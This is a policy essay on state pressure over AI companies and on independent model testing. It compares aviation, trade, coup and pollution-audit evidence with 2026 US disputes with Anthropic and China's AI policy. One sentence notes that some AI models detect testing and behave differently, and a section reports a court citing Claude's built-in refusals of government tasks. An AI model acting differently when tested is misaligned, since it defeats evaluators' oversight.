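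NIST recovered better than most. It chose its newest encryption standards, published in 2024, through an open competition in which researchers from many countries attacked one another's designs for years. Teams made up largely of Europeans created several of the winners. Outsiders could examine the mathematics and the objections themselves, so they did not have to trust NIST's motives.

Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, draws a similar lesson from the internet. In the early 2000s the Bush administration blocked .xxx, a web domain for pornography. Pyzyk argues that this one intervention permanently damaged faith in the independence of American-led internet governance and helped Russia and China argue against it. Pyzyk probably overstates the effect, since the domain went ahead in 2011 and American influence survived for years. But Pyzyk also warns that the government's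 attacks on Anthropic could damage NIST's standing, which fits what happened after 2013, when foreign experts judged the NSA's new proposals by its earlier conduct.

### Where AI differs

Aircraft certification is slow enough for several regulators to take part. Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017, and EASA's second review took almost two years. AI companies release important new models every few months, so a foreign tester that needs a year will report on a model that most customers have stopped using. This time pressure pushes testers towards accepting the company's own results, which is how several of the failures above began.

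AI also has no equivalent of the aviation agreements. No treaty obliges an ally to accept an American test of a model, so Europe wouldn't automatically repeat a mistake by CAISI. But allies have no established right to see the American test data or routine for questioning it. They could build such a system without copying the weakness that allowed the MAX to be approved, for example by sharing test methods and raw results while each country still makes its own decision.

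Most governments can't withhold permission for a new model as the AEC or the FAA could withhold a licence. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with companies. Without the power to license, a tester isn't tempted to approve a model too early, but it also can't threaten to withhold approval, which is what finally made Volkswagen confess.

Outsiders can test a public model, much as the West Virginia engineers tested ordinary cars. They can't easily test a model that a company uses only internally, and the company can change a public one overnight. As with Huawei's equipment, testers need proof that the model they examined is the one in use. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did, and may then behave differently even though nobody programmed them to.

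The evidence of failure will also often be less clear. A crash has a date and wreckage, and when two similar crashes occurred, most of the world acted within three days of the second. An AI model's part in a cyberattack or fraud may stay hidden or disputed for months. If regulators act, a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it much faster than airlines can ground a fleet. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its files, so an independent test of such a model would have to come before its release.

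## Statistics and experiments on state pressure and independent auditing

The most useful studies of state pressure and independent auditing are about trade disputes, Cold War coups and factory pollution, so their value here depends on how far each result applies to AI.

### How often trade threats succeeded

Section 301 seems to have worked less often overall than in the cigarette cases, where all four governments opened their markets. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, quotes an analysis in which Section 301 threats failed to achieve even partial success more than half the time, and actual retaliation worked less than 20% of the time. *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy* (Elliott and Bayard, 1994), which assessed every Section 301 case that ended between 1975 and 1993, is very probably the source of these figures, since China Daily traces them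 to the book's publisher, the Peterson Institute for International Economics.

The low figure for retaliation may understate how well tariffs work. Washington usually retaliated only after a threat had failed, so it faced the governments most determined to resist. The count also leaves out governments that gave way before anyone opened a case. But "partial success" can mean a small concession, so even the threats that worked may have changed little.

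Other statistical comparisons of Section 301 cases found no sign that public threats, such as published lists of products that could face tariffs, improved the results. Weak evidence suggests that countries Washington targeted repeatedly were less likely to settle. American complaints succeeded more often when they also went through the GATT or the WTO, and governments were more likely to settle early in the bargaining than after a ruling.

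This record shows that governments often resisted Section 301, but it doesn't give the odds that an ally would resist a much larger threat over an AI law today. Washington rarely used Section 301 after 1995, because the rules of the new WTO generally barred members from judging trade disputes on their own (Cato Institute, 2022). President Trump revived it in 2017 and put tariffs on billions of dollars of Chinese imports, far more than the United States had targeted in the older cases.

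### Share prices and secret coups

Economists have also tried to measure what a company gains when its government uses power abroad. In *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011) studied five countries where the CIA tried to overthrow a government that had nationalised foreign companies' property: Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. They used declassified documents to date 22 secret events between 1952 and 1973, mostly decisions to approve, fund or cancel an operation. They checked whether the affected companies' shares did better after each event than the wider market would predict.

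Share prices rose after the authorisations, although the documents were top secret. For a company that had lost all its assets, the estimated gain was 9.4% within four days of an authorisation and 13.4% within 16 days. Most companies had lost far less. United Fruit's lost property in Guatemala was worth about 15% of the company's market value, which implied a gain of 2.4% over four days. The average company in the study gained less than 2%.

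The companies' gains are unlikely to be due to chance. When Dube and colleagues shifted the authorisation dates by 5 to 40 days in either direction, the effect disappeared. Decisions to cancel an operation pushed share prices down. The gains remained when the researchers excluded every day on which the *New York Times* had mentioned the country and its leader. In the four countries where the coup succeeded, about three quarters of the companies' total gain came from the secret authorisations, before the coup took place.

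But the clear effects came from only three companies, one each in Congo, Guatemala and Iran. Of these, Anglo-Iranian Oil was British and mostly state-owned, and Union Minière was Belgian. Six American companies in Chile showed no clear reaction to the authorisations, and companies in Cuba showed none at all, perhaps because the press had already reported on the American plans. The evidence of leaks for American companies therefore comes mainly from United Fruit.

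Dube and colleagues show that a secret government decision can be worth a lot of money to a company and that the secret can reach investors. This gives a company a reason to cultivate officials even when it asks them for nothing. The study doesn't show that companies caused the coups, and the researchers could not tell who had traded on the secrets or whether company profits influenced the decisions more than fear of Communism did. The gains in the study came from coups, so their size has no bearing on AI companies, but these companies also stand to gain or lose from decisions that a few officials make in private.

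### What client governments bought

*Commercial Imperialism?* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2013) examines whether American exporters benefited when the CIA put a foreign leader in power or helped one stay there. It covers 166 countries from 1947 to 1989. In 51 of them, the CIA successfully supported a leader at some point, typically for about 21 years in total. Chile, for example, counts as CIA-supported from 1964 to 1970 and from 1973 to 1988, but not in 1971 and 1972, under Salvador Allende.

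Their statistical model has roughly this form:

*log(imports from the US ÷ GDP) = country effect + year effect + β × CIA support + other factors*

The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as distance from the United States, and the year effect removes worldwide changes. The estimate of *β* therefore mostly compares each country's trade in years with CIA support to its trade in years without it. The researchers read the estimate, 0.293, as a 29% increase in imports from the United States. In an average country, this would raise these imports from 0.20% of GDP to 0.26%.

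Total imports did not rise, so American goods replaced those of other countries. The client countries did not sell noticeably more to the United States in return. Berger and colleagues also tested three more innocent explanations:

- If the intervention had simply made trade easier, imports should have grown most in the goods that America was best at producing. They grew most in goods where American producers were relatively weak.
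- If the new leaders had simply been friendlier to capitalism, they should have bought more from other Western countries too, but they did not.
- American loans and aid did increase, but they could account for at most 16% of the effect.

The extra imports seem to have come from government purchases. CIA support raised imports of American goods by about 10% where government spending was 7.7% of the economy, and by about 37% where it was 27.7%. The researchers found no sign that client governments had lowered their tariffs, but their crude measure recorded only the publication of new tariff schedules.

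The main estimate of 29% is uncertain. When the researchers compared only the years just before and after support began or ended, the estimate fell to 8.5% and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this method understates the effect because CIA support covered only part of the first and last years. That is reasonable, and imports rose in the first full year of support and stayed higher afterwards. But the 29% estimate still compares long periods in which a country may have changed in many other ways.

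These leaders owed their power to Washington, so the size of the effect can't be applied to modern Germany or Japan. The sample included Italy and Greece, but most of the heavily affected countries were poorer and weaker. The more relevant finding is that governments shifted their purchases with no detectable change in their tariffs. An ally that wanted to please Washington could likewise buy American models for its ministries without changing its AI law, and anyone who watched only the law would miss the shift.

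### When national security met antitrust law

A government that values a company for security reasons may also regulate it less strictly at home. O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* examines 11 episodes between 1916 and 2015 in which national security or foreign policy affected American antitrust enforcement. In seven, these concerns conflicted with the economic case.

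| Episode | What security or foreign policy favoured | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Railway price-fixing, 1943 | No prosecution during the war | The government quashed the case |
| International oil cartel, 1952 | A weaker case or none | A criminal investigation became a civil suit, which ended in settlements and withdrawals |
| United Fruit, 1953 | Delay, then a mild settlement | Delay, a renewed suit and a modest settlement |
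| Uranium cartel, 1970s | Probably leniency towards allied countries' producers | One American company paid a $40,000 fine, and no foreign company faced charges |
| AT&T's telephone monopoly, 1974 | Keeping the network together | The government broke up the company |
| Transatlantic airlines, 1984 | An end to the investigation | President Reagan stopped it |
| Defence mergers, 2015 | Stricter review, by the Pentagon itself | The Pentagon withdrew its proposal |

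Security concerns prevailed in five of the seven cases, although O'Keefe could only guess at the motive in the uranium case. In six cases, these concerns favoured leniency towards the companies, and only AT&T failed to benefit. In the other case, in 2015, the Pentagon wanted tougher scrutiny of mergers.

The oil case shows how a company can exchange service to the state for leniency. After Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, the US government wanted American companies to help sell Iranian oil through a consortium. The companies, which already had enough oil elsewhere, made clear that they would join only for the sake of national security and insisted on antitrust immunity for producing the oil. The Justice Department agreed, and then dropped the allegations about production and refining from its own suit.

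The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against United Fruit days after the coup in Guatemala. According to O'Keefe, officials had postponed the suit in 1953 to protect the company's position there. After the coup, the State Department stopped objecting, partly because it wanted to show that the United States wasn't the company's servant. This was the only case O'Keefe found in which the government used antitrust enforcement against a company for an unrelated foreign policy purpose.

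The airline case shows that an ally can sometimes win. The liquidators of a bankrupt British airline accused British and American competitors of plotting to ruin it with low fares, and the Justice Department began a criminal investigation. Britain, which was preparing to privatise one of the accused, British Airways, protested and refused to approve new discount fares that American airlines wanted to offer. Reagan then ended the investigation to reduce the tension. Britain had protected British Airways by threatening American companies' business, as China later threatened Airbus's.

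Five out of seven isn't a reliable estimate of how often security prevails over economic arguments in antitrust conflicts. O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI, looked for episodes whose security aspects earlier writers had discussed at length, so his method misses ordinary cases in which security officials had no opinion, as well as any pressure that stayed secret. Economic arguments have prevailed more often since the late 1970s, in two of the last three conflicts, as courts and officials came to see protecting competition as the main purpose of antitrust law. O'Keefe thinks this trend could reverse if security becomes as important as it was in the mid-twentieth century. In 2019 a federal appeals court suspended an order against the chip designer Qualcomm, partly because the defence and energy departments said the order threatened national security.

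An AI tester inside the US government is in some ways more exposed to political pressure than the Justice Department was. The president helped settle five of the seven conflicts, and a president can overrule CAISI, a small unit of the Commerce Department, at least as easily. Antitrust officials could also cite a law that companies had broken and take them to court. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, so its staff have no comparable legal duty to cite if they are ordered to treat a company leniently.

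### A game about the AI race

Some researchers have used games to explore possible future events. In Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and AI companies while imaginary models become more capable over several years. The people who ran 43 of these games reported that races between the teams were destabilising, that states reached agreements but struggled to make them last, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with national ones. As the models grow more powerful, government players have more reason to secure the companies' cooperation with money and protection, or to take control of them.

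A game like this can help officials notice a problem they had not considered, but it is weak evidence for a forecast. The designers decide which moves are possible and how hard each one is, so players will nationalise companies more often in a game that makes it easy. Players have a few hours instead of years, and don't risk their jobs or their shareholders' money. The organisers also judged the results of their own games, with no control group. Their reports show that closer ties between states and companies are a plausible result of an AI race, but 43 games can't show how likely that is in the real world.

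### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on independent testing comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants that could cause serious pollution have had to pay a private auditor to measure their emissions each year. Auditors needed technical qualifications, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But each plant chose its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one typically cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

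Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try another arrangement. Their study covered 473 plants over two years. They picked about half of the plants at random and made four changes to the audits there:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
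3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' received more money.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also secretly checked some of those plants to see how accurate the ordinary audits were. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The reports on dust and soot were especially suspicious. Auditors reported 73% of plants just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) and only 7% above it. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

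The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. This suggests that the new incentives made the difference, rather than more honest or skilful auditors. Average emissions from plants in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

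A simple calculation helps to explain why the changes worked together. Let *g* be what an auditor gains from a false favourable report, *q* the chance of getting caught, and *L* the loss that follows. Lying pays if

*g > q × L*.

Suppose a lenient report brings an auditor future work worth 10 (*g*). If the chance of getting caught (*q*) is 20%, the loss from getting caught (*L*) must be more than 50 to make honesty the better choice. Under the old system, *g* was high because a lenient auditor could expect more business, and *q* was close to zero. Random assignment and central payment lowered *g*, the repeat readings raised *q*, and the better pay raised *L* because auditors had more to lose if the regulator excluded them.

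Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus in the second year helped on its own, but the trial can't show that changing who pays would be enough. The Huawei centre suggests that taking away a company's choice of tester may matter more than changing who pays.

The regulator's willingness to act also mattered. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of the plants, so plants had good reason to clean up once it could trust the reports. In a country where nobody acts on a bad audit, more honest auditors might not reduce pollution at all.

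### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit ratings in more developed markets show a similar pattern. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the borrowers whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. On average, Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did. Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers in 1974, and its ratings then rose to match those of Moody's.

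Duflo and colleagues cite two more recent studies. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap was wider where the agency paid by borrowers seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The internal monitoring team was more accurate than the team with closer links to the business side, and the difference between them predicted later downgrades.

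These studies were not randomised trials, and an agency that works for borrowers may see confidential information that justifies a better rating. But this wouldn't explain why the gap grew with the amount of business at stake. Together with the Gujarat trial, these studies make it likely that testers skew their findings in a company's favour when that company can reward them.

### What AI testing could copy

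Much of the Gujarat system could work for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, an outside body could assign the testers, and a different group could repeat some of the tests without warning. The companies would still pay for the testing but could no longer reward a friendly tester.

Some parts of the trial would be harder to copy in AI. The trial had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas AI has few leading developers and few groups qualified to test their models' most dangerous capabilities. Randomly assigning testers does little when there are only three candidates, and a tester that offends one large developer may lose much of its work. The fund would have to pay enough to keep specialists available even when a company refuses to deal with them.

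Accuracy is also harder to judge for AI models than it was in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same chemical at the same outlet. A model's test results depend on how skilfully and persistently someone tries to make it misbehave, so two honest teams may disagree. If a second team finds a dangerous capability, it has shown that the first team missed something, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence because both teams may have missed the same thing. Paying testers to agree with one another, as the accuracy bonus in effect did, might discourage them from trying unusual attacks.

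More fundamentally, the Gujarat trial made auditors less dependent on companies, but not on the state. The regulator there wanted accurate reports. If the government running the fund also wants its own AI companies to win, it can reward leniency itself, with a larger budget or a promotion. That reward is then the *g* in the calculation, and removing the company's money doesn't eliminate it. A second check by an ally's testers would help, as Europe's later review of the 737 MAX did.

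None of these trials or statistical studies measured a government's influence on AI evaluators. Researchers could test for national bias fairly cheaply by giving evaluators identical results, labeling them at random as coming from a domestic or a foreign company's model, and comparing the risk ratings. This would not measure the effect of a direct order from a minister, which no experiment could easily reproduce.

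## How closely governments and AI companies are tied today

American tobacco companies, aircraft makers and chemical firms could usually count on their government's help abroad, but it is less clear that today's AI companies can. In 2026 the US government promoted American AI around the world while fighting one of the leading developers in two courts. China's government has long treated AI as a source of national strength, though it has also fined its companies and told them which chips to avoid. Policy documents record what each government wants from its companies, but contracts, court rulings and delayed products are better evidence of how much of that it gets.

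### An American promise to retaliate

The White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion*, which President Trump signed in February 2025, promises tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that hurt American companies. A measure qualifies if it is "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds" or intellectual property to a foreign government or the firms it favours. Any one of these is enough, so a law that treats European and American companies alike can still be a target if officials think its penalties are too high. Thailand was able to keep its ban on cigarette advertising because the ban applied equally to domestic and foreign companies, but equal treatment would offer less protection here. In choosing a response, officials must also consider regulations that "could inhibit the growth or intended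 operation" of American companies, and almost any safety rule could do that.

Trump also told the Trade Representative to set up a process for American businesses to report foreign rules that harm them disproportionately. A company can therefore ask for help without filing a formal Section 301 petition.

The memorandum never mentions AI. Much of it concerns taxes on digital services, and it singles out the taxes of seven countries, including France, the United Kingdom and Canada. In it, Trump promised that his administration "will act, imposing tariffs", but the fact sheet published with it, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Issues Directive to Prevent the Unfair Exploitation* (2025), promised only to "consider responsive actions like tariffs". The memorandum is good evidence that Washington was willing to threaten allies over technology rules, but it doesn't show that Washington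 would carry out the threat over AI.

### Allies as customers

In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, which is meant to make American AI the world's standard and have allies build on American technology. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, contrasts this with the Biden administration's approach, which relied heavily on restricting exports of advanced chips and angered allies. But the USSC, an Australian research centre that studies the United States, points out that partners must accept tighter export controls and security requirements in return.

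The law firm Davis Polk counts about 16 actions on international policy among the plan's more than 100. Some of them aim to reduce Chinese influence in international bodies. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) notes that the plan also faults the UN, the OECD and the G7 for "advocating burdensome regulation". China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, whose members are mostly American allies, so the plan is largely objecting to what allies want.

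Major technology companies welcomed the deregulation at home and the promotion overseas in Trump's AI action plan, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the plan "a bold step", according to TRT World's *What's Trump's AI action plan*. Some AI safety advocates also gave many of its recommendations qualified support.

On the day the administration published the plan, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create what became the American AI Exports Program. American companies form groups that offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. If the Commerce Secretary designates a package, it joins the program's "menu" of packages that US officials will offer to foreign buyers. Designated packages may also get referrals for federal financing and priority in the government's own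 export licensing, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The program has been slow to produce results. The law firm Steptoe dates its launch to October 2025, and companies could submit packages only from April to June 2026. On 6 July the International Trade Administration (2026), the Commerce Department's export agency, announced that it had received 78 applications and that the designations were still to come. The applications show that companies want the government's help, but not that any ally has bought a package, let alone adopted the American "standards, and values" that the Department of Commerce hopes to spread with them.

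### Defence contracts

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. These sums are small for a frontier company. By February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, and even the full $200 million would have been less than 2% of that.

The Pentagon therefore had little financial leverage over Anthropic. If anything, the military depended more on the company, whose Claude models it was already using on classified networks. This was unusual among the cases so far, since United Fruit and the chemical industry were much more dependent on Washington than the reverse.

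### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself, or for mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons. It also argued that AI could assemble scattered data, much of it legal to buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military operations.

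Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a timeline based on the court record. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language.

Officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei objected that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. Anthropic refused the terms on 26 February.

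Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, as the trade publication MeriTalk reports, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) calls this the first such designation of an American company. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also barred contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, so it was more damaging than losing one contract.

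### Two courts, two answers

The government had used two separate laws, so Anthropic (2026) had to challenge the designations in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August, finding that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its position. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage. Her ruling also barred other measures meant to cut the company off from the federal government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

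The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Under the law at issue, a supply-chain risk is the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Writing for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing overseas military operation. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing lawful military work.

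Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but their accounts of why the government acted are hard to reconcile. Lin concluded that the government was punishing criticism, while the majority in Washington saw a customer excluding a supplier that had refused an essential contract term. Each view has some support. In mid-February a senior official told a reporter that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand", which sounds more like punishment than risk management. But a model that may refuse a lawful order during an operation is also a real problem for a commander.

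That problem would justify buying from someone else, but it is less clear why the Pentagon had to go further. The law permits exclusion only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government could simply stop buying Claude. The best counterargument is that contractors might still have built Claude into systems they made for the Pentagon. A contract clause could probably have prevented that without a label that the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries.

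Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, and only one person, a fellow at a think tank close to Trump, filed in support of the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left all government contractors less certain of their position.

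On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that had shown no hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

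### What compulsion achieved

The government made it expensive for Anthropic to refuse to serve, but did not force it to. The government never used the Defense Production Act, and the company kept its two prohibitions. Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its customers were outside defence. A smaller developer that depended on defence work would have found it much harder to refuse.

The penalty may have had more influence on Anthropic's competitors. A day after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI signed its own agreement for work on classified systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement contained similar limits, but the company accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI may have wanted the contract anyway, so the timing alone doesn't prove that it acted out of fear.

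The September ruling could also affect safety work. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and outside testers check whether those refusals hold. The majority treated a developer's ability to build in refusals as part of the evidence of a security risk. The ruling covers only what the Pentagon and its contractors may use, so Anthropic can keep the refusals for everyone else. But a company that wants defence contracts now has a reason to make fewer promises about what its models will never do.

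Allied governments could use the Pentagon's reasoning too. If an American company's power to alter its model makes it a risk to the American military, it is surely also a risk to a European ministry that runs on the same model. The ministry also has to worry that the US government might order the change.

### A voluntary review

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces. It told officials to design a voluntary review of the most capable models, which works as follows:

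1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, mainly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

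The order also states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence for new models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves new drugs. Trump had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's summary.

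The review looked less voluntary within a month. On 12 June the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman publicly called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for the limited release. On 8 July the government allowed OpenAI to release the model generally.

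### Is it a licence?

Conner argues in two articles that the US government now in effect licenses AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. The administration sets the standards, decides who gets early access, and tells companies when they may release a model. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies could hardly treat a request as optional. *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, asks which models the system covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

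Conner works for a think tank close to the Democratic Party, but some conservatives and industry figures were also worried. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's first priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

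Unlike the current arrangement, a licensing law would make an unapproved release illegal, and it would normally set criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. In June 2026 OpenAI broke no law by planning an open launch, but it chose to delay. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking and accountability. On that view, the companies bear many of the burdens of a licence but lack protections such as a right of appeal.

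Semafor offers a less alarming reading, that the government hardly has a system to hide yet. That is plausible for the early months. The evidence for licensing in practice is mainly one release that was delayed by 12 days, shortly after a rival was punished. The delay shows that the government could hold back a model by asking, but no company has yet tested what would happen if it refused.

The administration finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. Only participating companies could see it, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Sources told Axios that the framework covered only closed models, which a company keeps on its own computers, and that it didn't clearly define a national security risk. During the review, the company would have to limit its employees' access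 to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Various officials would conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the secrecy also left allies uncertain, including about whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued in September for information about the framework. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a delay is due to a safety review or political favouritism.

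### Companies that push back

AI companies have also fought each other over American law. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million that opposed strict state rules on AI. Anthropic instead backed a California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. When companies disagree this much, a government that wants to support the industry has to choose which companies to side with.

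In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some basis in theory, because a large company can afford tests that might bankrupt a small one. But Amodei's proposals targeted frontier companies, so they would burden Anthropic at least as much as any other company.

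Many companies that had supported Trump were also unhappy. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes an industry that had counted on a hands-off administration. By June, some in the industry missed the milder Biden-era rules. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals, whose open models the framework doesn't cover. The restrictions show that the government cared about more than its national champions' sales.

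These quarrels are evidence that American companies are not arms of the state, but weaker evidence that the companies and the state will disagree over policy abroad. The disputes concerned military contracts, the release of new models and domestic law, and none of them gave a company a reason to object when Washington threatened a country that wanted to fine that company. Companies can also cooperate closely with the government while in open conflict with it. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon in August 2026 when it took part in the new review, and after its victory in San Francisco it said it wanted to work "productively with the government" on national security.

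Companies that favour stricter rules help foreign regulators. When an American developer calls for mandatory outside testing at home, the US government has more trouble presenting a similar European requirement as an attack on American business.

### China's plans and its chosen companies

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan a year. In August 2025 it added targets for more than 70% of the country to be using a new generation of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

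American lobbyists often describe these plans as a well-run machine. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group that Meta has funded, said that China was executing its plan "relentlessly", and used this to argue for the American one. The record is more mixed. The government gave each of its five early AI champions a field to develop for the whole country:

- Baidu got self-driving cars.
- Alibaba got city management.
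- Tencent got medical imaging.
- iFlytek got speech.
- SenseTime got computer vision.

Of these, Alibaba now makes some of China's strongest general-purpose models. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models are at least as well known abroad, were not on the list. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and attracted official attention mainly after it had succeeded. China's government has been better at supporting AI in general than at predicting which companies would succeed.

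### How China controls its companies

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, which include upholding "core socialist values". If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. These requirements are much closer to a formal licence than anything in Executive Order 14409. A 2017 law also requires every organisation to assist the state's intelligence work. A Chinese company that refused to let the military use its model for two purposes, as Anthropic did, would have little chance of defending that decision in court.

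The Chinese state sometimes pushes its companies to serve goals that hurt them commercially. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei instead of the American company Nvidia. The training failed repeatedly, which delayed the model. A month later the newspaper reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. Both steps helped Chinese chip makers at the expense of Chinese AI developers.

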